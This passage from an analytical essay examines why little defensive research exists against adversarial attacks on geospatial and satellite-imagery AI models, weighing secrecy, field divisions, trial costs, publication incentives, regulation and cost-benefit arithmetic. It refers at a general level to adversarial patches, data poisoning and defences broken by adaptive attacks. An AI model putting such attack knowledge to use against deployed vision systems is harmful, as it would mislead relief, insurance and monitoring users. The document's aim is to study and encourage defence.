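The rest of Pierson's account makes a large hidden programme less likely. Pierson describes agencies that still scan most images by hand and run repeated pilot projects without putting the results into service. An agency that has barely begun to rely on a model has had little reason to build elaborate defences for it.

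Some defensive research is plausibly kept secret, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Secret work does not help a relief agency or a farm insurer, which can only use published defences.

### Divided fields

Research on defending geospatial models falls between security, computer vision and geography, which each have their own journals and conferences. Security researchers tend to value work that assumes a realistic attacker, computer-vision researchers better scores on shared datasets, and geographers methods that explain or map places. A careful test of a defence for a flood-mapping model may seem too applied to security researchers, too narrow to computer-vision researchers and too technical to geographers.

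The agendas written in these fields do seem to describe different subjects. Rao and colleagues, who presented theirs at a conference on geographic information systems, propose masking locations in training data, filtering malicious prompts, and testing with questions about geographic common sense whether poisoned feedback has made a model less truthful. None of this would help against an altered satellite image. An agenda by He, addressed to arms-control specialists, starts from models that someone deceives about weapons. Du and colleagues, who come from computer vision, reviewed physical attacks in 2021 and found that nearly all of them concerned faces, people and traffic signs seen from the ground. They named two studies of aerial images, neither of which had tested a printed pattern from the air.

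*The Critical Challenges of GeoAI* (Jain, 2026), a position paper for a workshop at Arizona State University, lists geographers' concerns about these models. They worry that models trained in one region fail in another, that training data underrepresent some places, that high-resolution images threaten privacy, that policymakers cannot see how a model reached its answer, and that only rich institutions can afford to train one. The list does not include deliberate attacks. Because the paper is only a few pages long, the omission suggests only that attacks were not among the first concerns to come to mind. It does not show what geographers would say if asked about them.

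Good methods have still spread across these divisions. Projected gradient descent, Expectation Over Transformation and cleaning with diffusion models all came from general machine learning, and remote-sensing researchers adopted them within a few years. Pedram Ghamisi's many collaborations also show that a group can work on both sides. Division may therefore delay research without preventing much of it. It may also make researchers overlook each other's results, as Xu and colleagues overlooked the outdoor car trial.

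The shortage may be partly due to a divide between geospatial and security research. One test would be to count how often papers on geospatial attacks and papers from security conferences cite each other, then compare the result with the same count for a field such as self-driving cars.

### Cost

Field trials take a lot of time and organisation. The car and desert trials required approvals, drones and hired photographers. Preparation adds to the work. Du and colleagues took 1,408 photographs of their two sites to design their patches and check them on a computer before the outdoor test. Practical difficulties also made them leave some combinations of conditions untested.

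Satellite images may be a smaller obstacle than they seem. CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single sharp image. Suppose the price is $300 and a trial needs 100 pairs of images, with and without a pattern on the ground:

200 × $300 = $60,000

If ten patterns fit into each image, the cost falls to $6,000. Those ten patterns would share the same light and weather, so they would give less information than patterns imaged on ten separate passes. Images taken to order usually cost more than archive images, and researchers would also have to make the patterns and find a site. Even so, many university groups could afford a pilot study with a few images.

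Cost is a poor explanation for the shortage of defences in general. Researchers can test a filter or an adversarially trained classifier on a graphics processor, without flying an aircraft. Adversarial training does require much more computation for large models because it adds gradient calculations. That may be one reason researchers have mostly tried it on small classifiers and not on geo-foundation models, but this is conjecture.

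### Incentives

An attack needs to work only once to make a paper, whereas a defence should withstand every attack that reviewers and later researchers can think of. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A defence withstands all ten attacks in only 11% of cases, so a young researcher who needs a publication within a year may reasonably choose to work on an attack instead.

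The record of defences in general machine learning supports this account, because anyone who publishes a defence has reason to expect that new attacks will break it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

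The surplus of attack papers that Youqian Zhang counted in reviews of AI security also fits this explanation, but it could have other causes. Attacks may take less time than defenses, or reviewers may accept attack and defense papers at the same rate but receive more attack papers.

Weak defences are also easy to publish, which is a problem for this explanation. The two image-cleaning studies were published without an adaptive test, which could only have made their results look worse. Researchers gain little by running one if reviewers don't insist on it. Incentives may therefore explain the poor testing of defences better than they explain the number of defence papers, particularly as the survey by Xu and colleagues included similar numbers of attack and defence studies.

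This explanation is plausible but untested. Some machine-learning conferences publish rejected papers along with the reviews, so researchers could compare acceptance rates for attacks and defences and check how often reviewers ask for adaptive tests.

### Low perceived need

People who fund or choose research may think that other problems matter more. They can point out that nobody has confirmed an optimised attack on a working geospatial model, that analysts still check many results, and that ordinary attacks transfer poorly to some models an attacker cannot inspect. Models also make mistakes every day without being attacked, and some of these are urgent for developers, such as a flood map that fails in a new country.

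Pierson states this order of priorities openly, arguing that the United States has enough oversight and too few systems in use. The paper recommends that every computer-vision project have a sponsor among its future users, criteria for entering service, and a date on which it ends if it has not met those criteria. None of the main recommendations is about attacks on models. The closest is to retrain models continually and test them on unusual cases and across sensors, which would help against new camouflage.

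The evidence is mixed, however. DARPA and IARPA started GARD and TrojAI, so at least some people in government saw a need. Pierson also reports that agencies are cautious about AI partly because they want it to resist manipulation. If so, officials see the danger but respond by keeping people in charge instead of paying for better defences.

That response will work less well if agencies take Pierson's advice and let machines scan first. Pierson also wants satellites to process and filter images on board, to save time and to keep working when communications fail. If the model then missed an object, the satellite might never send any image of it to the ground, as in the attack on the cloud detector.

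Low perceived need probably explains more of the shortage of civilian defensive research than secrecy or trial costs do. A forestry agency, for example, has few secrets and can test a filter without a drone, but it may never have encountered anyone who wanted to fool its model.

### Fear of helping attackers

Most of the visible evidence suggests that researchers are not holding back for fear that a published attack could serve as instructions. Du and colleagues released the code and data for their car patches, hoping to encourage more research on robustness. Xu and Ghamisi published their altered images, and the GARD teams released software containing many attacks for free.

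Publication is easy to defend in these cases because the methods were already well known from work on everyday photographs. A hostile state learned little that it could not have worked out, while defenders got examples to train and test on. The value of publication is harder to judge when a paper reveals a specific flaw in a working system. *Firefly*, for example, described weak downlinks on satellites that operators cannot easily repair in orbit.

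Governments fear helping an adversary, but the 2026 limits apply to images, not research methods. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American supplier, and Iran had other sources.

The fact that some researchers published openly proves little about others, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. This explanation remains conjecture because there is no survey, nor even a good example of a withheld geospatial study, to support it.

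### What rules and standards require

Regulation could create a need for defences where no attack has done so. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to doing this for some civilian systems. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must address threats including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, and leaves such details largely to technical standards. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

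Many geospatial models fall outside these duties. Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army's supplier also sells the system for civilian use, the Act covers the civilian version. Even then, Article 15's duties apply only to uses on the Act's high-risk list, which does not mention remote sensing as such. The table gives a likely reading of four cases, though courts and regulators could decide otherwise.

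| Use of the model | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Finding missile launchers for an army | No, because of the military exemption |
| Mapping crops or forests for official statistics | Probably not, because this use is not on the list |
| Deciding which fires get crews first | Probably, because the list includes setting priorities for emergency services |
| Acting as a safety component in an electricity network | Yes |

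The exemption covers the models that hostile states have the strongest reason to attack. Governments can still set their own rules for these models. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take practical countermeasures. However, the directive applies only to weapon systems, which excludes a model that only marks buildings for an analyst. Pierson adds that NGA and other intelligence agencies hold their images to standards of provenance, consistency and reliability, but that US agencies lack clear doctrine on how a model's confidence and errors should affect an analyst's conclusions.

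NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists security and resilience among the qualities of trustworthy AI. A separate report, last revised in 2025, classifies attacks on machine learning, including evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and describes the known defences and their limits. A geospatial developer could use the report as a checklist, but it is written for every kind of AI, so it has no standard test for a change detector that uses 13 spectral bands or for a pattern that a satellite will image once a week.

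Companies can currently sell many kinds of geospatial model in Europe or the United States without showing that anyone has tested them against adversarial attacks. Buyers can require such a test in the contract, which for most civilian uses would probably be quicker than waiting for a law.

### Is the neglect a mistake?

There are reasonable arguments against doing more defensive research. Attackers usually have cheaper options than an optimised pattern, as Zhang and colleagues argued in a report for RAND. Signatures block many digital attacks without new machine learning, and when attacks are rare, adversarial training can lose more accuracy than it saves. Geospatial researchers can also wait for better defences from general machine learning and adapt them, as they have done with diffusion models.

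A rough calculation shows what the case depends on. Suppose a model looks for 10,000 objects and misses 7% of them through ordinary mistakes, or 700. Attackers try to hide another five and succeed 90% of the time, so the model misses 4.5 of those on average. Research that cuts ordinary misses by a tenth finds 70 more objects. Research that cuts the attackers' success by a tenth finds 0.45. For the same money, security research is the better choice only if a deliberately hidden object matters at least

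70 / 0.45 ≈ 156

times as much as an ordinary one.

A single deception could easily matter in arms control, because people choose what to hide, and they hide what matters most. One missile launcher may well matter more to the searchers than 156 lorries. In a crop survey, a single deception almost never matters, because one false field distorts a national harvest estimate no more than one accidental error does.

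The calculation also assumes that equal spending brings equal progress. Early work in a neglected area may achieve more, because nobody has tried the simple methods yet. If the same money halved the attackers' success, 2.25 more objects would be found and the threshold would drop to about 31. But adversarial robustness has been hard to achieve in general machine learning, so the money might achieve much less.

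Those who think the neglect is a mistake can also point to timing. Pierson writes that agencies and companies are designing the next satellites and command systems now, and that later changes will be harder and more expensive. Pierson uses this to argue for faster adoption, but it applies equally to security. Operators can retrain a model on the ground within months, while a satellite that doesn't sign its data may stay in orbit for years. The absence of known attacks also offers little reassurance.

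Neither side can settle the question for the whole field, because users differ so much in how many attacks they face and in the value of what those attacks hide. A forestry agency can reasonably spend its next research grant on how models handle clouds and unfamiliar trees. A monitoring agency that uses a model to choose which nuclear sites its analysts look at has much less excuse for neglecting attacks. Researchers who propose a new defence can run an adaptive test without an aircraft, a secret model or a new satellite image, so even a small chance of attack justifies the test.
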